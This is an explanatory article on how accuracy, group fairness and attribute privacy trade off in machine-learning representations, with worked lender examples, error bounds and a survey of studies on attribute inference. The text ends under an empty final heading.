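# Accuracy, group fairness and attribute privacy in learned representations: why no single training objective is best on all three

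## What do accuracy, group fairness and attribute privacy mean for a learned representation?

A learned representation is a list of numbers that a machine-learning model computes from an input, such as a photograph, a medical scan or a loan application, and then uses to make predictions. A hospital can share representations instead of the scans, and a phone can send them to a server instead of the photos. One representation can also be used for many prediction tasks, including some its designers did not plan for.

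Developers and regulators want predictions from a representation to be accurate and to treat demographic groups alike (group fairness). They also want the representation to reveal nothing about attributes such as sex or race to someone who obtains it (attribute privacy). Improving one of these can help or harm another, and which happens depends heavily on how they are defined. "Fair" has several incompatible meanings, and a useful definition of "private" must specify what the attacker sees and which attribute the attacker wants to infer.

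### Encoder, representation and classifier

Call the input $X$ and the target label, the thing the model should predict, $Y$. An *encoder* computes the representation $Z$ from $X$. A *classifier* then computes the prediction $\hat{Y}$ from $Z$:

$$X \longrightarrow Z \longrightarrow \hat{Y}.$$

Every layer of a neural network outputs a list of numbers, so the choice of which layer ends the encoder is partly a convention. A common choice is the last layer before the output. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, note that even a linear model can be treated as having an encoder, which outputs $X$ unchanged. Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the prediction matches the label, $\Pr(\hat{Y}=Y)$.

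The classifier's only input is $Z$, so the encoder has to keep whatever in $X$ helps predict $Y$. Ordinary training does not make the encoder discard the rest.

### Overlearning

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, showed early on how much information a representation keeps beyond what its task needs. They trained networks on seven tasks and simulated an attacker who sees only the last-layer representation of each test input. The attacker ran the encoder on a labelled dataset half the size of the original training set, then trained a small network to predict the sensitive attribute from the representation.

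| Data | Target label | Attribute inferred | Guessing the commonest value | Attack on the representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace (faces) | gender | race | 42.5% | 62.2% |
| FaceScrub (faces) | gender | identity | 1.4% | 33.7% |
| Places365 (scenes) | indoor or outdoor | type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% |
| Twitter posts | author's age | author | 6.9% | 38.5% |
| Yelp reviews | review score | author | 15.9% | 33.1% |
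| Health records | mortality index above zero | age band | 16.0% | 32.5% |
| PIPA (heads cropped from photos) | identity | whether two heads share a photo | 68.5% | 88.0% |

In some rows, the task itself causes part of the leak. Each person in FaceScrub has one gender label, so predicting gender narrows down identity, but only slightly. Someone who knew each person's gender and always guessed the most common man or woman would be right at most 2.8% of the time, whereas the attack was right 33.7% of the time. UTKFace is the cleaner case because gender and race have almost no statistical association there (0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1).

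Song and Shmatikov also used UTKFace to train gender classifiers on faces of a single race, so the training data contained no racial differences to learn. They then tried to infer race from the classifiers' representations of faces of four races. Their accuracy was between 60.8% and 62.0%, depending on the race of the training faces, compared with 62.2% when the network was trained on all races.

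A gender classifier can pick up race apparently because the generic features that help to tell women from men also help to tell almost any face from any other. Song and Shmatikov compared networks trained for the original task with networks trained to predict the sensitive attribute, layer by layer, and found that the lower layers had learned very similar features early in training. They conjecture that more varied training data pushes networks towards such features, and they point out that a gender classifier trained on pictures of 500 people moved further from its random starting point than one trained on equally many pictures of 50 people. This evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison measures how far the features changed, not how much sensitive information they leak.

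Someone who holds the whole model can also fine-tune it to detect the attribute. With 2% as much data as the original training set, fine-tuning beat training from scratch by 13 percentage points on Twitter authorship and by 7 on FaceScrub identity, but it made no consistent difference on health records.

Current encoders show the same effect. In *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) ran brain scans from 150 people in one dataset and 69 in another through five pretrained encoders. They then trained a standard classifier to recover each person's recorded sex from the representations, and tested it only on people it had not seen. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies for each class, so a constant guess on a two-valued attribute scores 50%. The best result was 90.9% on the larger dataset and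 95.5% on the smaller. Even with an encoder trained on natural images and no medical scans, the classifier reached 79% and 87%.

In the same study, the encoder whose representations made it easiest to match two scans of the same person was also the one from which sex was hardest to recover (68% and 69%). So we can only say how much a representation leaks about a particular attribute, not how much it leaks overall.

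### Group fairness, with a lender as the example

A lender wants to predict which of 1,000 applicants will repay a loan. The label is $Y=1$ for those who repay. The *protected attribute* $A$ is the group membership used to judge fairness, and it splits the applicants into two groups of 500. In group 0, 60% (300 people) repay, and in group 1, 40% (200 people) do.

The difference between these shares is the *base-rate gap*:

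$$\Delta_{\mathrm{BR}} = \left|\Pr(Y=1\mid A=0)-\Pr(Y=1\mid A=1)\right| = |0.6-0.4| = 0.2.$$

It belongs to the data, and no choice of model changes it. The *demographic parity gap* is the same quantity with predictions in place of labels:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{parity}} = \left|\Pr(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=0)-\Pr(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=1)\right|.$$

Demographic parity holds when this gap is zero, which for the lender means equal approval rates.

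Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two alternatives that take the true label into account. *Equalised odds* compares people who have the same true label. Let $q_a(y)$ be the share of positive predictions among the people in group $a$ whose label is $y$. The criterion requires

$$q_0(y)=q_1(y)\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1.$$

With $y=1$ this equates the groups' true positive rates (the share of repayers who get a loan), and with $y=0$ their false positive rates (the share of defaulters who get one). *Equal opportunity* keeps only the condition for $y=1$: people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. *Accuracy parity* requires the model to be right equally often in both groups:

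$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=Y\mid A=0)=\Pr(\hat{Y}=Y\mid A=1).$$

A lender can easily meet one of these criteria and fail another. One lender might predict repayment perfectly, while a second, lopsided lender approves half of each group. The lopsided lender's 250 loans in group 0 all go to people who will repay, but it picks the 250 applicants in group 1 at random.

| Group 0 / group 1 | Perfect lender | Lopsided lender |
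|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 60% / 40% | 50% / 50% |
| True positive rate | 100% / 100% | 83% / 50% |
| False positive rate | 0% / 0% | 0% / 50% |
| Accuracy | 100% / 100% | 90% / 50% |

The perfect lender satisfies every criterion except demographic parity, which is the only criterion the lopsided lender satisfies. Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity rules out the perfect predictor whenever base rates differ, and that it allows careless selection in one group as long as the same percentage of each group is selected. This carelessness can arise without malice, simply because the lender has little data on group 1.

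Demographic parity is easier to justify when the labels themselves are suspect. If past decisions shaped the labels unfairly, a model that predicts them perfectly reproduces the unfairness while still satisfying equalised odds. Paul, Mathew and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Trade-offs in Computer Vision Between Attribute Privacy, Fairness and Utility*, associate demographic parity with this situation and leave it out of their study because their labels are mostly descriptive. They use accuracy parity instead, as a weaker form of equalised odds that lets a model trade one kind of error for the other. But it is weaker only when the groups have equal base rates. Suppose the lender approves 90% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in both groups. Equalised odds holds exactly, yet accuracy is 82% in group 0 and 78% in group 1, because group 0 has a larger share of repayers, whom the lender classifies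 more accurately than defaulters.

### The attacker

The *private attribute*, $P$, is the attribute that an attacker must not be able to infer. It may differ from $A$. In a study of celebrity photographs, for example, Paul and colleagues assessed fairness with respect to gender and privacy with respect to estimated skin colour.

In an attribute inference attack on a representation, the attacker has someone's $Z$ but not the $X$ behind it. The attacker also has a separate collection of inputs with known values of $P$, and can run the encoder on them, either because the encoder is public or because its owner answers queries. The attacker uses the resulting representations to train an ordinary classifier that predicts $P$ from $Z$, then applies it to the target's $Z$. The attack doesn't require the target's name or a second record of the same person.

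Many parties could be in this position. Song and Shmatikov consider a cloud service that receives representations from users' phones. In the brain-scan study, the party is anyone who obtains a hospital's released or leaked embeddings. *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (Zhao, Chi and colleagues, 2020) considers a service provider who has a legitimate use for customers' data but also wants to profile them.

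Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, assume that the attacker's labelled data comes from the same distribution as the model's training data. They concede that this favours the attacker, but it is better for a defender to overestimate an attacker than to underestimate one.

Deleting the sex or race column from the data before training does not protect the attribute, because other features stand in for it. A purchase history, for example, can reveal a shopper's age without listing it. Hardt and colleagues call such stand-ins redundant encodings, and they reject "fairness through unawareness" for the same reason. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, describes attacks that recover race or sex from the explanations even when the attribute appeared in neither the inputs nor the training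 data. For images, this defence is not available, because they have no separate column for the attribute.

### Representation, prediction or imputation

An attacker may not see the representation, because many services return only a score or a yes/no answer. Since the classifier computes $\hat{Y}$ from $Z$, the prediction cannot carry more information about $P$ than the representation does, and it usually carries far less. Scores can also reveal more than yes/no answers. On US census records, Aalmoes and colleagues attacked a model that predicts income and recovered sex with 58% balanced accuracy from its yes/no answers and 68% from its scores, and race with 56% and 61%. A claim that a model protects privacy can therefore be true of its decisions but false of its representation.

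Some attacks hardly use the model. *Robust Privacy* (2026) traces attribute inference to a study of a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin, in which the attacker combined the recommended dose with known facts about a patient to infer genetic markers. But an attacker who knows a patient's other attributes can often guess the missing one from general statistics, without access to the model. This is imputation, which is routinely used to fill gaps in survey data.

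In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) tested how much access to a model helps an attacker infer a sensitive attribute. They trained a network on Texas hospital records to predict surgical procedures, then had attackers pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic from a pool in which about 28% were. An attacker with 5,000 records of similar patients but no access to the model was correct for about 62% of the patients picked. An attacker who could also query the model got 60%, and one who could read its internal activations got 64%. These differences were within the margin of error. With only 50 records, the attacker without the model got 24%, the one who could query it got 33%, and the one who could read its ten most informative neurons got 50%.

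So access to the model helped when the attacker knew little about the population, and reading internal features helped more than reading outputs. An attack's raw success rate therefore can't be interpreted alone. *SoK* recommends comparing it with a guess from class frequencies and with a guess from the proxy features the attacker already has.

European regulators draw a similar line. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, excludes inferences that anyone could draw from the population at large from those that count against anonymity. If a bank's old loan data show that people with a certain profile tend to default, applying the pattern to a new applicant does not turn the old data into personal data about that applicant. One suggested check is to produce the released data with and without a person's record and see whether the inference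 still works. By this check an attack on someone's representation is more than a population inference. Remove the person's own $Z$ and the attacker has nothing left to classify. (The guidelines also require that the inference concern an identifiable person and be liable to affect that person's rights or interests.)

Attribute privacy differs from two better-known privacy concepts. *Membership inference* is an attempt to determine whether a person's record was in a dataset; the EDPB's example is working out from supposedly anonymous data that Alex belongs to a rowing club. *Differential privacy* limits how much any single record can change the output of a computation, which makes membership hard to detect. A network protected against membership inference in this way can still learn what women's brain scans have in common and reveal the sex of a woman whose scan it never trained on. Jayaraman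 and Evans found that differentially private training did not remove the attribute risk they measured. Adding noise to each person's data before release can hide attributes, but in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues it could also greatly reduce accuracy on the target task.

### Measuring the leak

Zhao and colleagues measure leakage by the *attacker's advantage*. Let $h$ be any rule that guesses a two-valued private attribute from $Z$. Then

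$$\mathrm{Adv}=\max_{h}\left|\Pr(h(Z)=1\mid P=1)-\Pr(h(Z)=1\mid P=0)\right|.$$

The first probability is the attacker's true positive rate (TPR) and the second is the false positive rate (FPR). An advantage of 0 means that nothing leaks, and 1 means that the attacker always infers the attribute correctly. A constant guess has an advantage of 0 even when its accuracy is high. In the census data that Aalmoes and colleagues used, 90% of people are white, so always guessing "white" is 90% accurate.

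Balanced accuracy carries the same information on another scale. For a given rule $h$ it is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\mathrm{FPR})\right]=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[1+(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\right].$$

If TPR is below FPR, the attacker can reverse every guess and turn the difference positive. The best attacker therefore reaches

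$$\text{best balanced accuracy}=\frac{1+\mathrm{Adv}}{2}.$$

The 95.5% in the brain-scan study corresponds to an advantage of 0.91. Sampling error aside, this is a lower bound, because the formula refers to the best possible rule and an experiment tries only a few. The measured advantage can be far below the true one. When Aalmoes and colleagues inferred race from the income model's scores with the usual cut-off of 0.5, they got 50%, an apparent advantage of zero, so an audit that stopped there would have passed the model. Adjusting the cut-off for the imbalance between groups gave 61%, an advantage of 0.22.

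The lender's case can be calculated without an experiment. Suppose an outsider sees only the perfect lender's decisions and wants to know each applicant's group. The best rule is to guess group 0 for everyone approved and group 1 for everyone refused. This rule guesses group 0 for 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, so the advantage is $0.6-0.4=0.2$ and the balanced accuracy is 60%. The outsider guesses correctly for 600 of 1,000 applicants, compared with about 500 by flipping a coin. The lopsided lender approves both groups at the same rate, so its decisions reveal nothing about an applicant's group.

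Even if a lender that predicts perfectly never recorded anyone's group, its decisions reveal information about group membership because they reproduce the difference in base rates. An outsider who has the lender's representation can guess an applicant's group at least as well as someone who sees only the decisions, because the outsider can apply the lender's classifier to the representation and guess from the result. For these applicants, any representation that supports perfect prediction therefore has an advantage of at least 0.2.

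## Why does removing group information cost accuracy?

To push the attacker's advantage below 0.2, the lender's encoder has to discard information that perfect predictions depend on, so the lender makes mistakes. An inequality gives the minimum number of mistakes using only the base rates and the attacker's advantage, so it holds for every encoder and training method.

Suppose that the attacker wants to infer the protected attribute itself, so that $P=A$.

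### The minimum error under demographic parity

Zhao and Gordon proved that if a predictor satisfies demographic parity, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least the base-rate gap:

$$\mathrm{Err}_0+\mathrm{Err}_1\;\ge\;\Delta_{\mathrm{BR}},\qquad \mathrm{Err}_a=\Pr(\hat{Y}\neq Y\mid A=a).$$

The proof has three steps. In it, $b_a$ is the base rate in group $a$, and $r_a$ is the share of that group predicted positive (for the lender, the approval rate).

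*Step 1.* Within a group, the approval rate can differ from the base rate only because of errors. Each refused repayer lowers the approval rate, and each approved defaulter raises it. The two kinds of error can cancel out in the approval rate, but both count in full towards the error rate:

$$|b_a-r_a|=\left|\Pr(Y=1,\hat{Y}=0\mid A=a)-\Pr(Y=0,\hat{Y}=1\mid A=a)\right|\le \mathrm{Err}_a.$$

*Step 2.* By the triangle inequality, going from $b_0$ to $b_1$ by way of $r_0$ and $r_1$ is at least as long as going directly:

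$$|b_0-b_1|\le|b_0-r_0|+|r_0-r_1|+|r_1-b_1|.$$

*Step 3.* The left side is the base-rate gap. Demographic parity makes the middle term zero, and Step 1 bounds the other two terms by $\mathrm{Err}_0$ and $\mathrm{Err}_1$.

For the lender, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.2. A lender that knows who will repay and which group each applicant belongs to can achieve exactly this minimum, in several ways:

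| Approval rate in both groups | Errors in group 0 | Errors in group 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | none | 100 defaulters approved | 100 |
| 50% | 50 repayers refused | 50 defaulters approved | 100 |
| 40% | 100 repayers refused | none | 100 |

The theorem sets the smallest possible total but not how it is split between the groups. At least one group must have an error rate of at least half the gap, which is 10% here. A lender can also do much worse than the minimum. The lopsided lender also approves 50% of each group, but it makes 300 errors because it chooses its group 1 borrowers at random.

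### From parity to privacy

Trained models rarely have exactly equal approval rates. If the middle term in step 2 stays in, the same proof gives

$$\mathrm{Err}_0+\mathrm{Err}_1\ge\Delta_{\mathrm{BR}}-\Delta_{\mathrm{parity}}.$$

Anyone who holds $Z$ can guess the group from the classifier's decision, so the parity gap can't exceed the attacker's advantage. Therefore

$$\mathrm{Err}_0+\mathrm{Err}_1\ge\Delta_{\mathrm{BR}}-\mathrm{Adv}.$$

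Zhao and Gordon state this bound using the *total variation distance* between the two groups' representations. This is the largest difference, over all sets of representations, between the two groups' probabilities of falling in the set. Each set defines a yes/no rule for guessing the group, so the distance equals the attacker's advantage.

The inequality is also a check on privacy audits, because it puts a minimum on the leak:

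$$\mathrm{Adv}\ge\Delta_{\mathrm{BR}}-(\mathrm{Err}_0+\mathrm{Err}_1).$$

Suppose a vendor reports a 3% error rate in each of the lender's groups and says its best attack reached an advantage of 0.05. The true advantage is at least $0.2-0.06=0.14$, so the vendor's attack was too weak. Putting a measured advantage into the error bound therefore doesn't give a guarantee, because a weak attack understates the true advantage and makes the unavoidable error look too large.

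### A looser bound, and a bound on the attacker

Zhao and colleagues later published a different version, which measures the difference between the groups' labels by the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. This runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. For a two-valued label it is

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}=H\!\left(\tfrac{b_0+b_1}{2}\right)-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[H(b_0)+H(b_1)\right],$$

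where $H(b)=-b\log_2 b-(1-b)\log_2(1-b)$ is the entropy, in bits, of a label that is positive with probability $b$. Their bound is

$$\mathrm{Err}_0+\mathrm{Err}_1\ge\tfrac{1}{3}D_{\mathrm{JS}}-\mathrm{Adv}.$$

This version is never tighter than the earlier bound, because $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ can't exceed the base-rate gap for such labels and this version uses only a third of $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$. For the lender, $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is 0.029. With no leak, this version guarantees at least about 5 errors among the 1,000 applicants, whereas the earlier bound guarantees at least 100.

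The same paper has a second version for small leaks:

$$\mathrm{Err}_0+\mathrm{Err}_1\ge\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{JS}}}-\sqrt{\mathrm{Adv}}\right)^2\quad\text{if }\mathrm{Adv}\le D_{\mathrm{JS}}.$$

A little algebra shows that this is at most half of $\Delta_{\mathrm{BR}}-\mathrm{Adv}$. So the simple difference is the one to use.

Zhao and colleagues also bound the attacker's error from below. Their bound uses the *conditional entropy* $H(A\mid Z)$, the average uncertainty about $A$, in bits, that remains after someone has seen $Z$. It is 0 if $Z$ gives the attribute away, and 1 if the groups are equally large and $Z$ reveals nothing. Any attacker who knows nothing about a person's $A$ except through $Z$ guesses wrong with probability at least

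$$\frac{H(A\mid Z)}{2\log_2\!\left(6/H(A\mid Z)\right)}.$$

This guarantee is valid but loose. An attacker who sees the perfect lender's decisions has 0.97 bits of uncertainty left, so the formula gives a lower bound of 18% on the attacker's error rate, but even the best attacker is wrong 40% of the time. When $Z$ reveals nothing, the lower bound is still only 19%, while the true error rate is 50%.

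In practice, nobody can observe the conditional entropy directly, so Zhao and colleagues' experiments used the prediction loss of a trained attacker instead. Apart from sampling error, that loss is never below the conditional entropy, so a weak attacker makes the guarantee look stronger than it is.

### How group sizes change the overall error

The bounds weight the two groups equally, but accuracy doesn't. If a share $\pi_a$ of people belong to group $a$, the overall error rate is $\pi_0\mathrm{Err}_0+\pi_1\mathrm{Err}_1$, and the bound becomes

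$$\Pr(\hat{Y}\neq Y)\ge\min(\pi_0,\pi_1)\,(\Delta_{\mathrm{BR}}-\mathrm{Adv}).$$

The way to satisfy demographic parity with the fewest errors is therefore to put them in the smaller group. Suppose the lender has 900 applicants in group 0 and 100 in group 1, with the same base rates as before. Approving 60% of each group produces 20 errors, all in group 1, while approving 40% of each produces 180 errors, all in group 0. A lender that maximizes overall accuracy chooses the first policy, which is 98% accurate overall but wrong about a fifth of group 1.

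Zhao and Gordon tested their theory on Adult, a standard dataset of about 45,000 people from the 1994 US census. The task is to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Men make up 67.3% of the dataset. Among men, 31.0% earn that much, compared with 11.3% of women, a base-rate gap of 0.197.

If a representation of these people revealed nothing about sex, the error rates for men and women would add up to at least 19.7%. The overall error rate would be at least 6.4%, and it could be that low only if every error were made on women. If every error were made on men, it would be at least 13.3%.

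An actual model doesn't necessarily lose that much accuracy. The bound sets a minimum for total error, not for the error added by hiding sex, and Zhao and Gordon's ordinary network already had error rates that summed to 0.275. A network could hide sex completely and make no more mistakes than this one without violating the bound. Experiments are needed to measure how much accuracy real models lose.

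### When hiding the group costs nothing

With equal base rates, the bound is zero. If the input also determines the label, the group can be hidden without losing accuracy, because a perfect predictor approves both groups at the same rate, and an encoder that outputs only this prediction gives the attacker no advantage.

Even when base rates are equal, demographic parity can reduce accuracy if the input predicts the label better for one group than for the other. Suppose there are two groups of 500 people, and 60% of each would repay a loan. The lender's records identify every repayer in group 0 but are uninformative about group 1. The most accurate policy is to approve the 300 repayers in group 0 and everybody in group 1, which produces 200 errors. This violates demographic parity because the approval rates are 60% and 100%. The best policy that satisfies parity approves 60% of each group.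 The lender must then choose at random in group 1, so errors there rise from 200 to 240.

Zhao and Gordon pair their negative theorem with a positive one: hiding the group can help to make a model equally accurate in both groups. Applied to a representation, it reads

$$|\mathrm{Err}_0-\mathrm{Err}_1|\le (n_0+n_1)+\mathrm{Adv}+d.$$

Here $n_a$ is the error rate of the best possible rule for group $a$, and $d$ is how often the two groups' best rules disagree, averaged over whichever group gives the smaller value. If labels are nearly noiseless and the same rule is best for both groups, removing group information moves the right side towards zero, and accuracy parity follows.

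But those conditions are hard to meet when base rates differ. The triangle inequality that proved the first theorem also shows that the upper bound here is at least the base-rate gap. If the representations are identical but the base rates differ, the same $Z$ must lead to different labels in the two groups, so either the best rules disagree or the labels are noisy. On Adult, the bound on the difference in error rates is at least 0.197, while the ordinary network's difference was only 0.115. The positive result is therefore useful mainly when base rates are close, when the negative result is weak anyway.

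### When a useful representation can be perfectly private

A lower bound on errors doesn't show that any encoder can achieve that bound. In the extreme case, the advantage is exactly zero and $Z$ is statistically independent of $A$. Information theorists call this *perfect privacy*. Zamani, Changizi and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint*, point out that fairness researchers call the same condition perfect demographic parity. A constant output satisfies it but carries no information about $Y$, so the question is when $Z$ can be independent of $A$ and still carry some.

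Suppose the encoder sees only $X$, and $X$ has finitely many possible values. Build a matrix $\mathbf{P}_{A|X}$ with one column for each value of $X$, listing the share of each group among the people with that input. Build $\mathbf{P}_{Y|X}$ in the same way for the labels. The people who receive a given representation $z$ have some mix of inputs, $\mathbf{p}_{X|z}$, and the whole population has the mix $\mathbf{p}_X$. Perfect privacy means that the groups appear in the same proportions in every such mix as in the population:

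$$\mathbf{P}_{A|X}\left(\mathbf{p}_{X|z}-\mathbf{p}_X\right)=\mathbf{0}\quad\text{for every }z.$$

So the encoder may shift the mix of inputs only in directions that $\mathbf{P}_{A|X}$ maps to zero (its *null space*). If the matrix is invertible, no such direction exists, so every $z$ has the same mix of inputs as the population, and $Z$ carries no information about $X$ or $Y$. Zamani and colleagues use this case to show that perfect privacy can leave a representation useless.

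Conversely, *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation* (Rassouli and Gündüz, 2017) shows that a perfectly private output can reveal something about $X$ if the null space contains a nonzero vector. It always does when there are more possible inputs than groups. In the paper's example, which has a two-valued attribute and four possible inputs, the best private output carries 0.91 of the 1.75 bits in the data.

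Information about $X$ may still be irrelevant to the label. For a private representation to be informative about $Y$, some vector $\mathbf{v}$ must satisfy

$$\mathbf{P}_{A|X}\mathbf{v}=\mathbf{0}\quad\text{and}\quad\mathbf{P}_{Y|X}\mathbf{v}\neq\mathbf{0}.$$

In words, it must be possible to change the mix of inputs in a way that changes the share of positive labels but not the group proportions. This condition is also sufficient, because an encoder can output one of two values, where the mix of inputs producing each value differs from the population's by a small multiple of $\mathbf{v}$, in opposite directions for the two values.

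Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar (2026), in *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy*, print a stricter condition as necessary, but their own numerical example fails it and still has a useful private representation. The example has four equally common inputs. Inputs 1 and 2 have the same distribution of the private attribute, and so do inputs 3 and 4. The chances of a positive label are 40%, 20%, 30% and 10%. An encoder that outputs only whether the input's number is odd or even reveals nothing about the attribute, yet it separates people with a 35% chance of a positive label from people with a 15% chance. ("Useful" is a weak word here. Both chances are below half, so a yes/no classifier would predict "no" for everyone anyway.)

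Photographs and scans have vastly more possible values than there are groups, so these constructions probably exist for them. But building them requires the exact joint distribution of inputs, labels and attributes, which a developer can only estimate.

What the encoder sees matters a great deal, and the lender shows how much. Suppose its encoder learns whether each applicant will repay but nothing else about them, including their group. Group 0 makes up 60% of repayers and 40% of defaulters, so

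$$\mathbf{P}_{A|X}=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix is invertible, so the only perfectly private representations are useless. The fewest errors the lender can expect among its 1,000 applicants are then:

| Attacker's advantage | Encoder also knows the group | Encoder knows only who will repay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 250 |
| 0 | 100 | 500 |

An encoder that receives the group as an input can make the groups harder to tell apart by refusing a few repayers in group 0 and approving a few defaulters in group 1. An encoder that doesn't receive the group must treat all repayers alike, so it can make the groups harder to tell apart only by making repayers harder to tell from defaulters. Rassouli and Gündüz prove a similar result for correlated variables with a joint normal distribution. Perfect privacy makes the output useless if the encoder receives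 only the data, but not if it also receives the private attribute. So withholding the group from the encoder can greatly increase the accuracy lost to privacy.

The last column also illustrates why Zamani and colleagues allow a small leak instead of none. The lender makes 25 fewer errors for each 0.01 of advantage.

### Equal opportunity can also be expensive

All these losses in accuracy come from making the groups look alike regardless of their labels. Equal opportunity seems to avoid the problem because it requires only equal true positive rates, which a perfect predictor already has.

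This escape depends on the input determining the label. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021), in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, showed that when it doesn't, equal opportunity alone can wipe out everything a model has learned. For some distributions, the most accurate classifier that satisfies it exactly is no better than one that gives everybody the same answer. Here is their small example, scaled to 800 loan applicants:

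| Group | Credit record | Applicants | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | weak | 300 | 135 (45%) |
| 0 | strong | 100 | 75 (75%) |
| 1 | weak | 200 | 150 (75%) |
| 1 | strong | 200 | 160 (80%) |

Approving everyone is the correct decision for 520 applicants, or 65%. The most accurate policy rejects only the group 0 applicants with weak records, which raises accuracy to 69%. But it approves just 36% of the group 0 applicants who would repay, compared with all of those in group 1.

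A milder version that satisfies equal opportunity is also less accurate than approving everyone. Refusing ten weak-record applicants in group 0 gains one correct decision on average, since it avoids 5.5 defaulters and loses 4.5 repayers. Those 4.5 are 2.1% of the group's repayers, so equal opportunity requires the lender to refuse 2.1% of the repayers in group 1 as well, or 6.6 people. The least harmful way to do this is to refuse about nine group 1 applicants with weak records, which loses more than four correct decisions. Any move away from approving everyone therefore lowers accuracy, so the credit records are of no use to a lender that must satisfy equal opportunity exactly.

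The problem in this example arises because nobody in group 1 has a record that would justify a refusal. Pinzón and colleagues prove that if each group contains some people whose chance of a positive label is above 50% and some whose chance is below 50%, then a classifier can satisfy equal opportunity and be more accurate than one that gives everyone the same answer. Detailed real-world data probably meet this condition most of the time. However, the condition doesn't guarantee a large improvement, and the theorem establishes only what can happen, not how often it does.

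### If the recorded labels are biased

Every bound here counts errors against the recorded label. If the records are unfair to one group, a model that departs from them may be correcting mistakes, and its measured loss of accuracy may not be a real one. This is a serious objection to reading the theorems as proof that fairness reduces accuracy. The same bounds apply if $Y$ is the correct label instead, but the minimum error then depends on the true base-rate gap, which may be zero.

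The triangle inequality also gives a minimum for the errors in the records. If the lender's two groups really repay at the same rate, the shares of wrong labels in the two groups must add up to at least 0.2. Wrong labels for 100 of the 500 people in group 1 would meet this minimum. Someone who thinks the whole gap is an artefact must therefore believe there are errors on that scale, and can look for evidence of them.

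Even then, demographic parity doesn't repair the labels. Suppose 60% of both groups would really repay, but an earlier lender wrongly recorded 100 of group 1's repayers as defaulters. A model that reproduces the records refuses these 100 people. A model that satisfies parity approves 100 of the 300 recorded defaulters, but the labels don't show which of them would repay. If it picks at random, about 33 will repay and 67 won't, and another 67 good borrowers are still refused. This makes 134 errors, compared with 100 for the model that reproduces the records. Parity has fixed the approval rate, but the lender needs additional information to identify the repayers who were wrongly recorded.

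A label can also accurately record an unfair situation. The Adult data can be correct about whether someone earned $50,000 even if employers underpaid women. If hiding sex makes a model predict income less well, that loss of accuracy is real. But an employer who uses past income to judge ability is predicting the wrong thing. Lower accuracy on that target is a poor reason to reject a fairer model, though making the model fairer doesn't make income a measure of ability.

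## How large is that cost on real data?

The bounds in the previous section give the fewest errors any model could make. Real models make more, partly because their inputs don't fully determine the label and partly because training doesn't find the best encoder. So when a fairer or more private model is less accurate, some of the loss may be avoidable.

### Two curves and three regions

*Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti, 2024) separates these causes with two curves that show the highest accuracy possible at each level of unfairness. The *label-space curve* describes an imaginary encoder that receives the true label and the person's group, so only the statistical link between labels and groups limits it. The *data-space curve* describes the best encoder that receives only the real input $X$.

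In the lender's case, demographic parity requires 100 errors among 1,000 applicants if the encoder's input shows both who will repay and which group each applicant belongs to. This is a point on the label-space curve. If the input shows only who will repay, parity requires 500 errors, which is a point on the data-space curve for that input.

No model can do better than the label-space curve. Results below the data-space curve are achievable with the data at hand, while results between the two curves are achievable only with more informative data. Better training can therefore improve a model that is far below the data-space curve, but a model already on that curve can improve only with more informative data.

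The label-space curve is flat at 100% accuracy for equal opportunity and equalised odds, because a perfect predictor satisfies both. For demographic parity, the curve drops below 100% when the permitted gap is smaller than the base-rate gap.

### Estimating the curves

Dehdashtian and colleagues' estimator, U-FaTE, looks for the encoder that minimizes

$$(1-\lambda)\,(\text{prediction loss})+\lambda\,\mathrm{Dep}(Z,A\mid Y=y),$$

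where $\mathrm{Dep}$ measures how strongly the representation depends on the group among people with the same label. For demographic parity, it measures the dependence among everyone instead. Setting $\lambda=0$ ignores fairness, and values close to 1 ignore almost everything else.

The encoder consists of a neural network that extracts features from the input and a final mapping from those features to $Z$. U-FaTE alternates between calculating the exact best final mapping for the current features and adjusting the network by ordinary training. Training an ordinary classifier on the resulting $Z$ then gives one point on the curve, and repeating the process for other values of $\lambda$ gives the rest. To estimate the label-space curve, U-FaTE also feeds the true labels and groups into the network.

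These estimates can be too low or too high. Training isn't guaranteed to find the best encoder, so Dehdashtian and colleagues expect their curves to be somewhat too low. The method also removes group information from the whole representation, which is more than a single fair prediction requires. But they fitted and measured the curves on the same samples, which can make accuracy look higher than it would be for new people.

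### What the curves look like

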